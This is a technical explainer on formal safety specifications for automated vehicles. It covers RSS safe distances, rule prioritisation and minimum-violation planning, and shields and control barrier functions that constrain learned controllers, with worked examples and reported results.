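For cutting in, a sideways safe distance is calculated in much the same way, assuming that both cars drift towards each other for the reaction time, then brake sideways. They must end up at least a small margin μ apart. A situation is dangerous only when the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. If a car swerves in just ahead of another, the sideways distance became unsafe last, so the swerving car has to stop its sideways movement. The other car hasn't broken a rule, but it must brake or steer clear if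 it can do so without endangering anyone else. The German motorway formula handles a cut-in by giving the following car three seconds to restore the gap.

When two cars drive towards each other in the same lane, the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances, and the car on the wrong side has to brake harder than the other.

At junctions, a car on the priority route may drive on as long as the other car can still stop before entering. A green light only gives priority, so if another car has run a red light and is stuck in the junction, an approaching car that has enough room to brake must do so. The same method applies to pedestrians, with smaller values. For someone standing on a residential street, assuming a reaction time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s² gives a radius of 50 centimetres that cars must be able to stay out of.

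A safe distance is harder to calculate for road users the car cannot see. If the car had to allow for a hidden vehicle approaching at any speed, it could never pull out from behind a building. RSS lets the car assume that hidden vehicles and people move at reasonable speeds, with limits that depend on the place and on who has priority. A car passing a row of parked vehicles may therefore assume that no pedestrian will dart out from between them. Koopman and colleagues agree that treating every parked car as hiding a child would bring traffic to a halt, but they want the assumption to change with the evidence, for example when a ball rolls into the street.

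RSS also lets the follower assume that the leader is keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead of it. If the leader isn't, and swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary car, the follower may have no time to stop. If the follower then hits the stationary car, it isn't responsible under RSS, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that it's unclear whether the leader can be blamed, since it wasn't in the accident.

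### The dispute over the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues justify that last assumption by noting that a follower at 30 metres per second would otherwise need about 45 metres, and that drivers on motorways often keep much less. But with the values from the worked example, their formula requires 103 metres at that speed. The formula can be realistic or extremely cautious, depending on four numbers that the paper leaves to regulators.

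Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, written for the company's open-source RSS software, proposes starting values: 1 second of reaction time for the automated car, 3.5 m/s² of acceleration, and 4 and 8 m/s² of braking, a rule of thumb from German driving schools. At 50 km/h these values give a gap of 41 metres, while German drivers learn to keep 25 metres, which is half the speed in km/h read as metres. Intel expects a large difference between the two braking values to keep a car out of dense traffic altogether. Other drivers move into the gap, the car drops back, and someone else moves in. Long gaps also reduce the number of cars a road can carry. At 25 metres per second, a lane of 5-metre cars with 78-metre gaps carries about 1,080 cars an hour, while the German half-speed rule allows 1,800.

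One way to shorten the safe distance without changing the assumptions about braking is to assume that the follower won't accelerate while it reacts if it isn't planning to. Intel decided against this, partly because a car can speed up unintentionally, for instance downhill, and partly because a legal minimum distance would apply regardless of the car's plans. Intel prefers to assume that a car accelerates only up to the speed limit.

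Sideways distances are even tighter. Two cars 2 metres wide, each in the middle of a 3-metre lane, have only half a metre to the line. Intel calculated that if human drivers need 2 seconds to react, they can pass each other safely only if neither accelerates sideways at more than about 0.1 m/s², and at that rate a lane change takes almost eight seconds. Its suggested values, 0.2 m/s² for drifting and 0.8 m/s² for correcting, just fit within that half metre, but any real swerve exceeds them.

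Permissive values have the opposite problem. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², 50% more than its value for the leader. Koopman and colleagues list reasons why a follower may brake worse than expected, including worn or overheated brakes, wet discs, a downhill slope, and a bend that uses up some of the tyres' grip. The road surface may also differ between the two vehicles, as when the leader brakes on cleared tarmac while the follower's tyres are on ice.

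Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe gap between two vehicles travelling at 25 metres per second. It was about 40 metres when both had good brakes and grip, and 727 metres when the follower was on ice and the leader on a good surface. Nobody would accept a 727-metre gap on a summer day, so the researchers propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as "flat, dry motorway" or "possible ice patches", and proving the car safe within each one. The car would switch between regions as conditions change and slow down, for example, before a bridge when the temperature is near freezing. This seems the most sensible answer to the dispute, though it depends on the car recognising ice before it needs to brake.

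Some researchers estimate the values from recorded traffic. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how vehicles will move, infers acceleration and braking limits from the past movements of surrounding vehicles, to make RSS less cautious. A project in Arizona described in IAM's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* aims to find the most representative values in American driving data. Both approaches make the values more realistic, but a driver who has only braked gently so far may be able to brake harder. Representative values describe normal driving, while the guarantee needs a limit that other drivers will almost never exceed.

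### How the gap compares with human driving

Maierhofer and colleagues found that more than a third of vehicles in the motorway recordings they checked broke a safe-distance rule of this type. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) chose milder values, setting the follower's braking at 6 m/s² and the reaction time at 0.6 seconds so that the RSS gap would roughly match the German half-speed rule. In drone recordings of German motorways, they still found 99,656 pairs of cars that at some point came closer than RSS allows. This suggests that drivers often break the half-speed rule they learned, although the count isn't a violation rate because one car can belong to several pairs.

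Their main purpose was to translate ISO 34502 into STL. The standard describes 24 critical motorway scenarios for testing automated vehicles, which combine three types of road section with two behaviours of the tested car (keeping or changing lane) and four of another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, approaching too fast from behind, or driving too slowly ahead). Every formula describes a situation that starts safe, on a given type of road, and becomes dangerous because of the vehicles' behaviour. Danger always means that both RSS distances are too short. An early version without the safe start was trivially true of recordings in which the cars were already too close.

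Reimann and colleagues tested seven of the 24 formulas on the 32,398 pairs that started safe and became dangerous. The formulas matched 74% of these pairs when the standard was read literally. This rose to 96% when the researchers also counted vehicles that were speeding up or braking, and relaxed the conditions on which vehicle was ahead. These figures measure how well the scenarios cover danger as RSS defines it. Other definitions give very different results. On the same recordings, Schneider and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found 144 dangerous cut-ins when danger meant less than four seconds to collision, and 7,219 when it meant a gap of less than two seconds.

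Police tolerate much shorter gaps than any of these formulas require. According to oesterreich.gv.at, Austrian drivers risk an entry on their licence record for a gap of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, which is 7 to 14 metres at 130 km/h. The example's values give a safe distance of 137 metres at that speed.

Arechiga (2019), at the Toyota Research Institute, used a different test of whether such rules are too conservative. *Specifying Safety of Autonomous Vehicles in Signal Temporal Logic* presents a set of STL contracts that rule out collisions if all traffic follows them, and reports preliminary evidence that they are no more restrictive than existing guidelines for safe human driving. The contracts could still be more conservative than actual driving, since a car that matches the guidelines exactly can leave more room than the drivers around it.

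### Current use and IEEE 2846

In 2019 Koopman and colleagues reported that Mobileye was using RSS in its test fleet of automated vehicles. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapted RSS to cars with human drivers, as a system that brakes early to prevent danger. More recently, *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applied it to driving software that runs outside the vehicle. These publications show research interest in RSS, but they are weaker evidence of what commercial fleets use today.

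The industry has made more progress on agreeing what a car may assume about other road users. IEEE, the engineering association, published standard 2846 in April 2022. For a set of scenarios, it defines the minimum assumptions developers must consider about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how a vehicle ahead might brake. The standard is still active, and IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) announces an amendment, 2846a, that adds scenarios and types of road user. The working group's eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, but not Mobileye.

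The standard doesn't require a particular technology, so a developer can comply without using RSS. IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the group's own page, says that the standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, and that compliance doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. A companion document from April 2025, IEEE 3321, explains how developers can find and validate values for the assumptions. Two companies could therefore follow both documents and still program their cars to keep different distances from the car in front.

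## Deciding which rule gives way when rules conflict

Suppose a van has broken down on a two-way street with a solid centre line. The lane is too narrow for a car to pass without touching the line, and a car that waits behind the van blocks the road. The car's specification requires it to stay at least one metre from stationary vehicles and forbids it to touch a solid line or block the road. Every plan breaks at least one of these rules, so a program that searches for a plan satisfying all three will find none, but the car still has to do something, even if it only stands still.

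Engineers could decide every such conflict in advance, but *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes this as cumbersome and often intractable. Twelve rules make 66 pairs, and conflicts can also involve three or more rules. The usual alternative is to rank the rules and have the car compute the least bad plan while driving.

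### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the ranking method they used at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that takes a complete course of events, including the movements of other road users, and returns a number. Zero means full compliance, and a larger number means a worse violation. A rulebook is a set of such rules with a priority order.

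The scores matter most when the car can't comply. If a speed-limit rule returns 1 for any speeding, it gives a car that has to exceed the limit no incentive to exceed it only slightly. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the seconds above the limit, or multiplying those seconds by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can.

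Under a rulebook, the car always has a plan it can choose, because some plan always violates the rules least. This makes a safety constraint weaker than an absolute prohibition, since the car can violate even the top rule, but only when every available plan does.

The order can be total, ranking every pair of rules, or partial, leaving some pairs unranked. For both kinds, Censi and colleagues define plan x as at least as good as plan y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, x scores better on some higher-ranked rule.

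### Three plans for the van

Suppose the car behind the van has three plans, with the following violations.

| Plan | Clearance | Solid line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 60 s |
| Cross the line with full clearance | 0 | 0.8 m over | 0 |
| Squeeze past | 0.3 m too close | 0.2 m over | 0 |

With a total order, the car compares plans lexicographically, which means it compares them on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. If the order is clearance, solid line, delay, squeezing past loses because it is the only plan that violates clearance. The car then waits, because crossing violates the solid-line rule. If the last two rules swap places, the car crosses, because crossing causes less delay than waiting. Squeezing past wins in only one of the six possible orders, which is delay, solid line, clearance.

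If a partial order puts clearance first but doesn't rank the other two rules, waiting and crossing both rank above squeezing past, and neither ranks above the other. Censi and colleagues consider this useful, because a specification can leave developers free to decide whatever its writers don't care about.

In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) make every pair of rules comparable. They sort the rules into classes, treat the rules within a class as equally important, and put the classes in a total order. They score violations from 0 to 1. If the highest-ranked class violated is the same for two plans, the plan whose worst score in that class is smaller wins. If the solid line and delay share a class, the result in the van example depends on the scales, so someone has to decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as a metre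 over the line. Suppose 0.8 metres over the line scores 0.4. If 60 seconds of delay scores 0.5, the car crosses, but if that delay scores 0.2, the car waits.

If the rule against crossing a solid line ranks above the rule against delay, the car will stay behind the line whether the wait is 60 seconds or six hours. Xiao and colleagues had this problem in a simulation where lane keeping outranked the minimum speed. The car's sensors reached only 20 metres, and it stopped behind a parked vehicle. To get the car moving for a comparison, the researchers shifted the parked vehicle slightly off the lane's centre. They note that a "reach goal" rule would have made moving the vehicle unnecessary, though that rule would presumably have to rank above lane keeping.

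### Finding the least-violating plan

A real car can choose from far more than three plans. In the van example, the car that squeezes past is 0.2 metres over the line and 0.3 metres too close. Moving another 0.3 metres sideways would give it full clearance and put it 0.5 metres over the line, which is better than crossing by 0.8 metres. The search for such plans is called minimum-violation planning.

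Xiao and colleagues first look for a plan that satisfies every rule. If there is none, they let the car violate the lowest-priority class of rules, while keeping the violation small, and search again. If that fails, they try relaxing only the next class, then both classes together, and continue upwards. With n classes, this can take up to 2ⁿ attempts.

The same search can also evaluate a proposed or recorded drive. The drive fails if the search finds a better one. In one test, the candidate drive violated only the minimum-speed rule, with a score of 0.682, and failed because the program found a drive with a lower score of 0.539. Even a slightly better alternative would make a drive fail, so the researchers suggest adding a "provisional pass".

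Another standard method minimises the violation of the top rule, holds it at that value while minimising the next, and works down the list. Halder and colleagues point out that this strict lexicographic comparison is too sensitive to small differences. If one plan violates the top two rules by 3.005 and 100, and another by 3.006 and 2, the method picks the first for an advantage of 0.001 on the top rule, although it is far worse on the second.

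Their solution is to sort each violation into a numbered severity band, so that tiny differences usually disappear. They then write the band numbers in binary, most important rule first, and read the whole string as one integer. In their example of a broken-down vehicle, collisions need one binary digit, lack of progress three, and leaving the lane two:

- Passing the vehicle and returning to the lane has bands 0, 1 and 1, which gives 0 001 01, or 5.
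- Staying in the lane without hitting anything, but making little progress, has bands 0, 5 and 0, which gives 0 101 00, or 20.
- A collision has bands 1, 4 and 0, which gives 1 100 00, or 48.

The planner chooses the option with the lowest integer, so the car passes. An ordinary optimiser can now solve the problem because it only has to minimise one integer. The planner tries random variations of steering and acceleration over the next three seconds, simulates each one, computes its integer and samples the next round near the best ones. It runs 20 rounds, starting with 1,000 variations per round and ending with 100.

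Halder and colleagues wrote 12 rules in signal temporal logic, with the vehicle's physical limits and collision avoidance at the top and keeping to a schedule at the bottom. They added a violation's duration to the usual robustness score, to distinguish a car that returns to its lane from one that stays out. They compared their planner with the rule-by-rule method on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public benchmark:

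| | Single integer | Rule by rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average solving time | 0.38 s | 4.9 s |
| Scenarios without a solution | none reported | 51.3% |

Where both methods found a plan, the plans were almost equally good. The high failure rate is probably due more to this implementation than to the rule-by-rule method in general, because the implementation used the same random sampling and discarded every sample that did worse on a higher rule. Halder and colleagues' optimiser also did at least as well as each of five others in 74% to 93% of scenarios, depending on the competitor.

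In a longer simulation, the car made way for an ambulance, returned to its lane and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in at an intersection. The planner takes 0.38 seconds on a workstation, which is too slow to run live because the simulated car replans every 0.2 seconds. The researchers plan to test the planner in the real world. They intend it only for situations where normal planning has failed, and want a safety operator or an automated check to approve each deliberate violation. Without approval, the car would make a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

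The bands can also reverse a ranking. If two plans fall in the same band for an important rule, a less important rule decides between them, even if one plan is noticeably better on the more important rule. Narrower bands reduce this problem but bring back some of the sensitivity to tiny differences. Engineers also still set the range of the bands by hand for each rule.

### Adding up penalties

Many planners add up weighted violations instead of ranking the rules. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) lists several driving benchmarks that score cars this way, including nuPlan and NAVSIM.

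For the van, suppose the penalty is 100 points per metre of missing clearance, 10 per metre over the line and 0.1 per second of delay. The total is 6 points for waiting, 8 for crossing the line and 32 for squeezing past, so the car waits. Now suppose oncoming traffic leaves no room to cross with full clearance. After 320 seconds, the penalty for waiting exceeds the penalty for squeezing past, and the car drives too close to the van. Enough small delay penalties can therefore outweigh a safety violation. If clearance ranks first, no amount of delay can make the car squeeze past.

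Halder and colleagues add that suitable weights vary a lot between scenarios and are easy to misinterpret. A weighted sum can also miss reasonable compromises. If three plans violate two rules by (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0), no choice of weights makes the middle plan the best. A lexicographic order would never choose it either, so this is not an argument for ranking the rules instead.

Weights can represent how people trade delay against minor infractions. Most drivers would wait a minute behind the van but not six hours, and a strict order can't express this unless someone writes a separate rule for long delays. Ranking is more convincing for collisions than for comfort or punctuality, and many designs combine the two methods. *Safe and Personalizable Logical Guidance for Trajectory Planning of Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) first discards plans that break RSS distances,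 then scores the rest by a weighted sum of efficiency, passenger preferences (such as not overtaking on the right) and consistency with the previous plan. Xu, Wang and colleagues adjusted the weights by experiment. Censi and colleagues also let developers merge equally ranked rules into a weighted sum.

The integer that Halder and colleagues use is a weighted sum. It preserves the ranking because the bands cap every violation score, and a one-step increase in the score for a more important rule always adds more to the sum than the worst possible scores on all the less important rules combined.

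### Who sets the order

nuTonomy's production rulebook had about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, in about a dozen ranked groups. They regarded every priority except human safety at the top as open for discussion, and argued that engineers should not choose the priorities that concern safety and liability. These should come from national or global regulation after an informed public debate.

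In one experiment with rulebooks, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, and the car cannot avoid a collision. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to brake and hits at a lower speed. If the rulebook ranks collisions for which the car would be at fault above those caused by others, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there, which is driving the wrong way. The car's maker avoids liability but the impact is harder, so the maker has an interest in the second ranking and the people in the wrong-way vehicle have an interest in the first.

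Censi and colleagues propose that regulators set a few priorities and developers set the rest. Developers may rank pairs of rules that the regulator left unranked, merge equally ranked rules, or add new rules at the bottom. The researchers proved that if the original rulebook ranks one outcome strictly above another, none of these changes can reverse that order. A regulator could therefore put clearance first and let each manufacturer decide whether not crossing the solid line matters more than avoiding delay. Neither choice would rank squeezing past the van above waiting.

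No such regulation had been agreed by 2023. That year, *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, a review by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, found no consensus on how, or how far, autonomous vehicles should follow prioritised rules.

Surveys can show what the public prefers. Chang and colleagues used Reasonable Crowd, a dataset in which people compared pairs of possible drives in 92 scenarios. They sorted 19 rules into seven groups because the individual rules could be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways. They ranked collisions and other safety-critical matters first and compliance with the road layout second. Their ranking agreed with the crowd on about 81% of pairs, roughly the same as machine-learning models trained on the data. That is close to the best one could expect, because the median participant agreed with the crowd's overall preference only about 84%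 of the time.

Using a separate rule order for each scenario raised agreement to 85–86%, though the researchers appear to have tuned these orders on the same answers they used to test them. In one scenario, several pedestrians came close to the car. The standard order favoured swerving to restore the clearance, but most participants wanted the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that it matters who caused the violation, which a score based only on distance does not measure.

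The rules' definitions also affected the results. When the researchers checked only whether the centre of the car was on the correct side of the road, instead of its whole body, the preferred drive changed in 69 comparisons and agreement fell to 79%. They also left out progress and comfort because of limitations in the dataset, so the survey doesn't show whether people would rather wait behind the van or cross the line, and a majority preference for crossing wouldn't make it legal.

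### Legal exceptions

The law often handles cases like the van with an exception instead of a priority. Manas and colleagues describe a framework that adds layers of exceptions to a base rule. The base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and an exception lets a car cross with caution to pass a stalled vehicle. A car that meets these conditions commits no violation, so crossing scores zero on all three rules and is the best option under either order. Under a priority, the car may cross only because another rule ranks higher, and the 0.8 metres still count as a violation.

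This difference would matter after an accident. A log can record that the car broke one rule to satisfy a more important one, but a manufacturer's ranking doesn't bind a court. Human drivers can sometimes plead necessity, arguing that they broke a rule to prevent greater harm, and the court decides whether to accept the plea. An exception written into the law settles the matter in advance for cases lawmakers foresaw. Priorities also cover unforeseen cases.

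Exceptions also depend on facts that the car has to establish. A broken-down van and a van waiting at a red light can look the same from behind, and a car that mistakes the waiting van for a broken-down one would treat illegal overtaking as lawful.

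## Making a learned controller obey the rules

Nobody can find the weights that make a neural network controller keep a safe distance, let alone correct them. Engineers can still enforce a written rule by putting a shield between the controller and the steering and brakes to block actions that would break the rule. Identifying those actions early enough is the difficult part.

### Computing a shield in advance

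Alshiekh and colleagues demonstrate their method on their water tank, which holds 100 litres. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out at all times. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The method has four steps:

1. **Model the surroundings.** Engineers write an abstract model of what can happen next. For the tank, it contains the ranges of the flows but not the heater, whose energy use the controller is learning to reduce. The model can be coarse, but it must include everything that can really happen.
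2. **Write the safety formula.** Engineers state the rules in temporal logic. Software translates them into an automaton, a simple machine that reads events one by one and enters an error state when they break a rule.
3. **Find the states from which safety can always be kept.** The software combines the model and the automaton into a game. The controller picks actions, and the surroundings pick any outcome the model permits. The software starts from the error states and works backwards, adding every state from which the surroundings can force an error whatever the controller does. When it finds no more, the remaining states form the "winning region".
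4. **Block actions that leave this region.** During operation, the shield allows an action only if every possible outcome stays inside the winning region.

The game for the tank has 602 states, and the finished shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. That limit follows from the rules, though none of them states it. An opened valve must stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could flow in and none flow out, so opening it at 93 litres could bring the level to 99.

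Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the controller never breaks the rules as long as the surroundings behave as the model permits. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, according to the model, taking that action would leave no reliable way to avoid a violation.

### A car approaching a wall

The backward calculation is small enough to do by hand for a car on a road divided into cells, with a wall at the end. The car's speed is the number of cells it moves per step, at most three. At each step, the controller raises the speed by one, lowers it by one or keeps it the same, and the car then moves at the new speed. A state consists of the speed and the number of free cells ahead.

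At speed 3 with one free cell, the car can slow only to 2 and hits the wall, so this state is dangerous. With no free cells, speeds 2 and 3 are dangerous for the same reason. The next round of the calculation adds speed 3 with two free cells, because the car would slow to 2 and use up both cells, which puts it in the dangerous state of speed 2 with no free cells. A further round adds no states.

| Speed | 0 free cells | 1 free cell | 2 free cells | 3 free cells | 4 free cells |
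|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | dangerous | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | dangerous | dangerous | dangerous | safe | safe |

Suppose the car is travelling at speed 2 with four free cells before a wall. If it speeds up to 3, it doesn't crash in this step, but it has only one free cell left, and at that speed every next action ends in a crash. The shield blocks speeding up. It allows the car to stay at speed 2, which leaves two free cells, enough to slow to 1 and then stop. A monitor that checked only for a collision in the next step would have let the car speed up.

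This car always moves as commanded. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 overview, describes a delivery drone that the wind may push diagonally off course. In one cell next to two buildings, the drone can fly north or east, and the wind could cause a collision either way. The calculation marks that cell as dangerous, however unlikely a collision is.

### Before or after the controller chooses

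A shield can either give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the controller's choice when it is unsafe. Replacement works even with a finished controller that was not designed for shielding. During training, however, the learning program may attribute the reward from the replacement action to the controller's original choice. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the controller rank actions and the shield take the first safe one.

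One test of shielding used a simulated car that learned to drive around a block. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall, and the software computed the shield in two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. The work of computing a shield depends only on the rules and the model, so the size of the neural network controlling the car made no difference.

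### Accepting a small risk

A worst-case shield exists only if the controller can always obey all the rules. The controller can't do so if the rules conflict, as they did behind the broken-down van, or if the model lets other drivers swerve into the car at any moment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) use probabilities instead of assuming the worst case. They observe the other agents to estimate how often those agents make each move. For each action the controller could take, software then calculates the probability of an accident within the next ten steps, assuming the controller acts as safely as possible afterwards.

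One shield decides which actions to allow by comparing the risk of each with that of the safest action available. With a strictness of 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest, so if the safest carries a 1% risk, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 2%. The safest action is always allowed, so the controller always has at least one option.

Jansen and colleagues tested this on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots and avoids ghosts. In a small maze with one ghost, the learning program won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. Against three ghosts, it won 7% with the shield and 1% without it. Against four ghosts, it never won, although the shield still raised its score. The researchers explain that a shield that looks only ten steps ahead can't help the player avoid encirclement long enough to finish the game.

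Other shields set a fixed limit, such as a 5% risk of an accident within 20 steps. The total risk can still exceed this limit, because at each step the shield calculates the risk of an action as if all later actions will be safe. Suppose the controller takes a 5% risk at each of 20 steps, although a perfectly safe action is always available. The shield allows every action, but the probability of an accident over the 20 steps is 64%. Shields that also count past risks avoid this problem, but according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* they tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

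A limit of zero has drawbacks too. In one of the overview's experiments, the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone in each cell. With a limit of zero, the drone learned to fly all the way around a building. With limits of 3% and 5%, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or a limit of zero.

### The MiniGridSafe toolkit

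Few reinforcement learning researchers have used shields. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) attribute this to poor software and the effort of writing a model in a specialised language. Their library, TempestPy, computes a shield from such a model and attaches it to a standard training program. They also built MiniGridSafe, which provides small grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving opponents and generates the model automatically.

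Pranger and Könighofer tested shielding in a world where an agent has to reach a goal without slipping into lava. On slippery tiles, the agent has a 10% chance of slipping north or south, depending on the tile. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for falling into the lava. They trained agents with shields that limited risk to 1% or 0.1%, and agents without a shield, and averaged five runs for each setting. The shielded agents got high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. The unshielded agents also learned to get reasonable rewards, but they kept falling in throughout training.

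In another world, an opponent tries to catch the agent. A shield with a limit of zero treats the opponent as if it always made the move worst for the agent. With this shield, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent effectively.

These results show how much a shield helps when its model is right. MiniGridSafe generates the model and the world from the same description, so they always match, but nobody can generate a model of real traffic this way. The software also stores every state individually, so it only works for small worlds.

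### Checking actions during operation

The number of states grows quickly with the number of moving objects. One robot in a warehouse with 1,000 possible positions has 1,000 states, but four robots have 10¹² combined states. Jansen and colleagues reduced one version of Pac-Man from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹² by leaving out the dots, which don't affect safety. Computing the shield for their largest maze still took five and a half hours on one processor.

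Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid analysing states that never occur. They test their method on a game in which two snakes move through corridors and must not collide. While a snake is in a corridor, the software analyses the next crossing for every position the other snake might have reached by then. Looking 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, looking 20 steps ahead took up to about three seconds, and looking close to 30 steps ahead took more than ten seconds on average. They can't guarantee a maximum time, so they recommend the method only for machines that can wait for the answer. That rules out a car on a motorway, which can't stop and wait as a warehouse robot can at a crossing.

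A car can save time by checking only the manoeuvres its controller proposes. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) does this for a language model that makes driving decisions. The model receives a written description of the traffic and ranks three manoeuvres, such as "decelerate and follow the lane". SANDRA translates each manoeuvre into a temporal logic formula and can add traffic rules, such as keeping a safe distance. It then computes the reachable set, which contains every position and speed the car could have at each moment while obeying the formula and avoiding the space other vehicles may occupy. If the set becomes empty, the car cannot complete the manoeuvre safely, and SANDRA tries the next one. If all three fail, the car carries out an emergency plan, such as braking to a stop.

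In one example, a car approaches a junction at 7.7 metres per second with the instruction "drive faster". The model's top-ranked action is to accelerate into the right lane, but the reachable set for this is empty after 2.4 seconds because the vehicle ahead may occupy all the remaining space. The second-ranked action also fails, but slowing down in the same lane passes. With the traffic rules added, slowing down fails too, because the car is already going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids. The car therefore makes an emergency stop.

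Lin and colleagues compared SANDRA with DiLu, an earlier driving system that also uses a language model but has no formal check. The table shows the results for dense traffic on a simulated four-lane motorway, with 30 runs of six seconds each. "Likely movements" means that SANDRA planned for other vehicles to keep their speed, and "all movements" means that it planned for everything they might do.

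| System | Runs without a collision | Average distance in those runs | Time in emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 94.8 m | not applicable |
| SANDRA, likely movements | 73.3% | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| SANDRA, likely movements and traffic rules | 96.7% | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| SANDRA, all movements | 100% | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| SANDRA, all movements and traffic rules | 100% | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

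Allowing for all movements prevented every collision and only slightly reduced the distance driven. Adding the traffic rules reduced the distance much more, partly because many runs began with the car already too close to the one ahead, so it had to brake first. Thirty short runs are too few to establish a collision rate for real driving.

The exact reachable set is usually impossible to compute, so SANDRA uses one that is slightly too large. If this set is empty, the manoeuvre is unsafe, but a set that isn't empty doesn't prove that a safe path exists, so the emergency plan is essential. The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while the language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, took 5.56 seconds. Checking all 12 possible manoeuvres was faster than waiting for the model's answer, so the model isn't needed here to find a safe manoeuvre, but it is useful for choosing a sensible one.

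### Control barrier functions

The shield for the car and the wall does nothing until the last moment at which the car can still stop. A control barrier function intervenes gradually by limiting how fast a safety margin may shrink. Engineers define a margin h that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the boundary, and require

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. If α is 0.5 per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by at most 5 metres per second, and a margin of 2 metres by at most 1 metre per second. At zero the margin must not shrink, so a car that starts with a positive margin never crosses the boundary.

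For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the gap alone is a poor choice of margin, because braking changes the speed first and the gap only later. A better margin is the distance left over after full braking, h = d − v²/2b, where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the strongest braking. The inequality then becomes a limit on the acceleration a:

−v − (v/b)a ≥ −αh

At 10 metres per second, with b = 4 m/s² and α = 0.5, this gives the following limits.

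| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5 m | 40 m | accelerate at up to 4 m/s² |
| 32.5 m | 20 m | keep its speed or brake |
| 22.5 m | 10 m | brake at 2 m/s² or harder |
| 12.5 m | 0 m | brake at 4 m/s² |

If the controller proposes an acceleration above the limit, the software applies the closest permitted value. A larger α lets the car brake later but makes it brake harder. Because the software doesn't have to list any states, the method suits continuous quantities such as speed. However, engineers have to find a margin for which the machine can always satisfy the inequality. Full braking always satisfies it in this example, but a good margin is much harder to find for a car among many moving vehicles. Jansen and colleagues cite 2019 work by Cheng and colleagues, who used barrier functions to restrict what a learning program may try.

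### Changing the objectives during operation

A car that never moves satisfies most safety rules, so a shield that only blocks dangerous actions can't ensure that the car moves. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) built a shield that also enforces goals, such as repeatedly returning to a charging station. It takes a trained controller that assigns a probability to each action, and sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero. Each time the robot doesn't take an available action that would move it towards the goal, the shield makes that action more likely the next time.

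An operator can set the strength of this push, γ, while the robot is running. Suppose the controller gives a 2% probability to turning towards the charger, and γ is 0.05. After four missed chances, the shield adds 4 × 0.05 to this probability, raising it from 0.02 to 0.22. It then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1, which leaves about an 18% chance of turning towards the charger. The operator could raise γ when the battery is low. Operators can also add new goals without retraining the controller.

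Anand and colleagues tested the shield on 383 random grids, 5 to 13 cells wide, for 100,000 steps each. A stronger push made the robot visit its goal more often but earn less reward, especially when the goal was far from the rewarding cells. At a similar reward, the robot with the shield visited its goal much more often than a robot whose controller the researchers had simply made more random. They didn't compare their shield with the closest existing ones because the software wasn't available.

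### Shields and penalties

Subtracting reward for dangerous actions is simpler than building a shield and needs no model of the surroundings. But the controller has to make mistakes to learn from them, and nothing guarantees that it will stop making them. In Alshiekh and colleagues' grid world, a shielded robot reached the highest reward, while an unshielded robot with large penalties did not.

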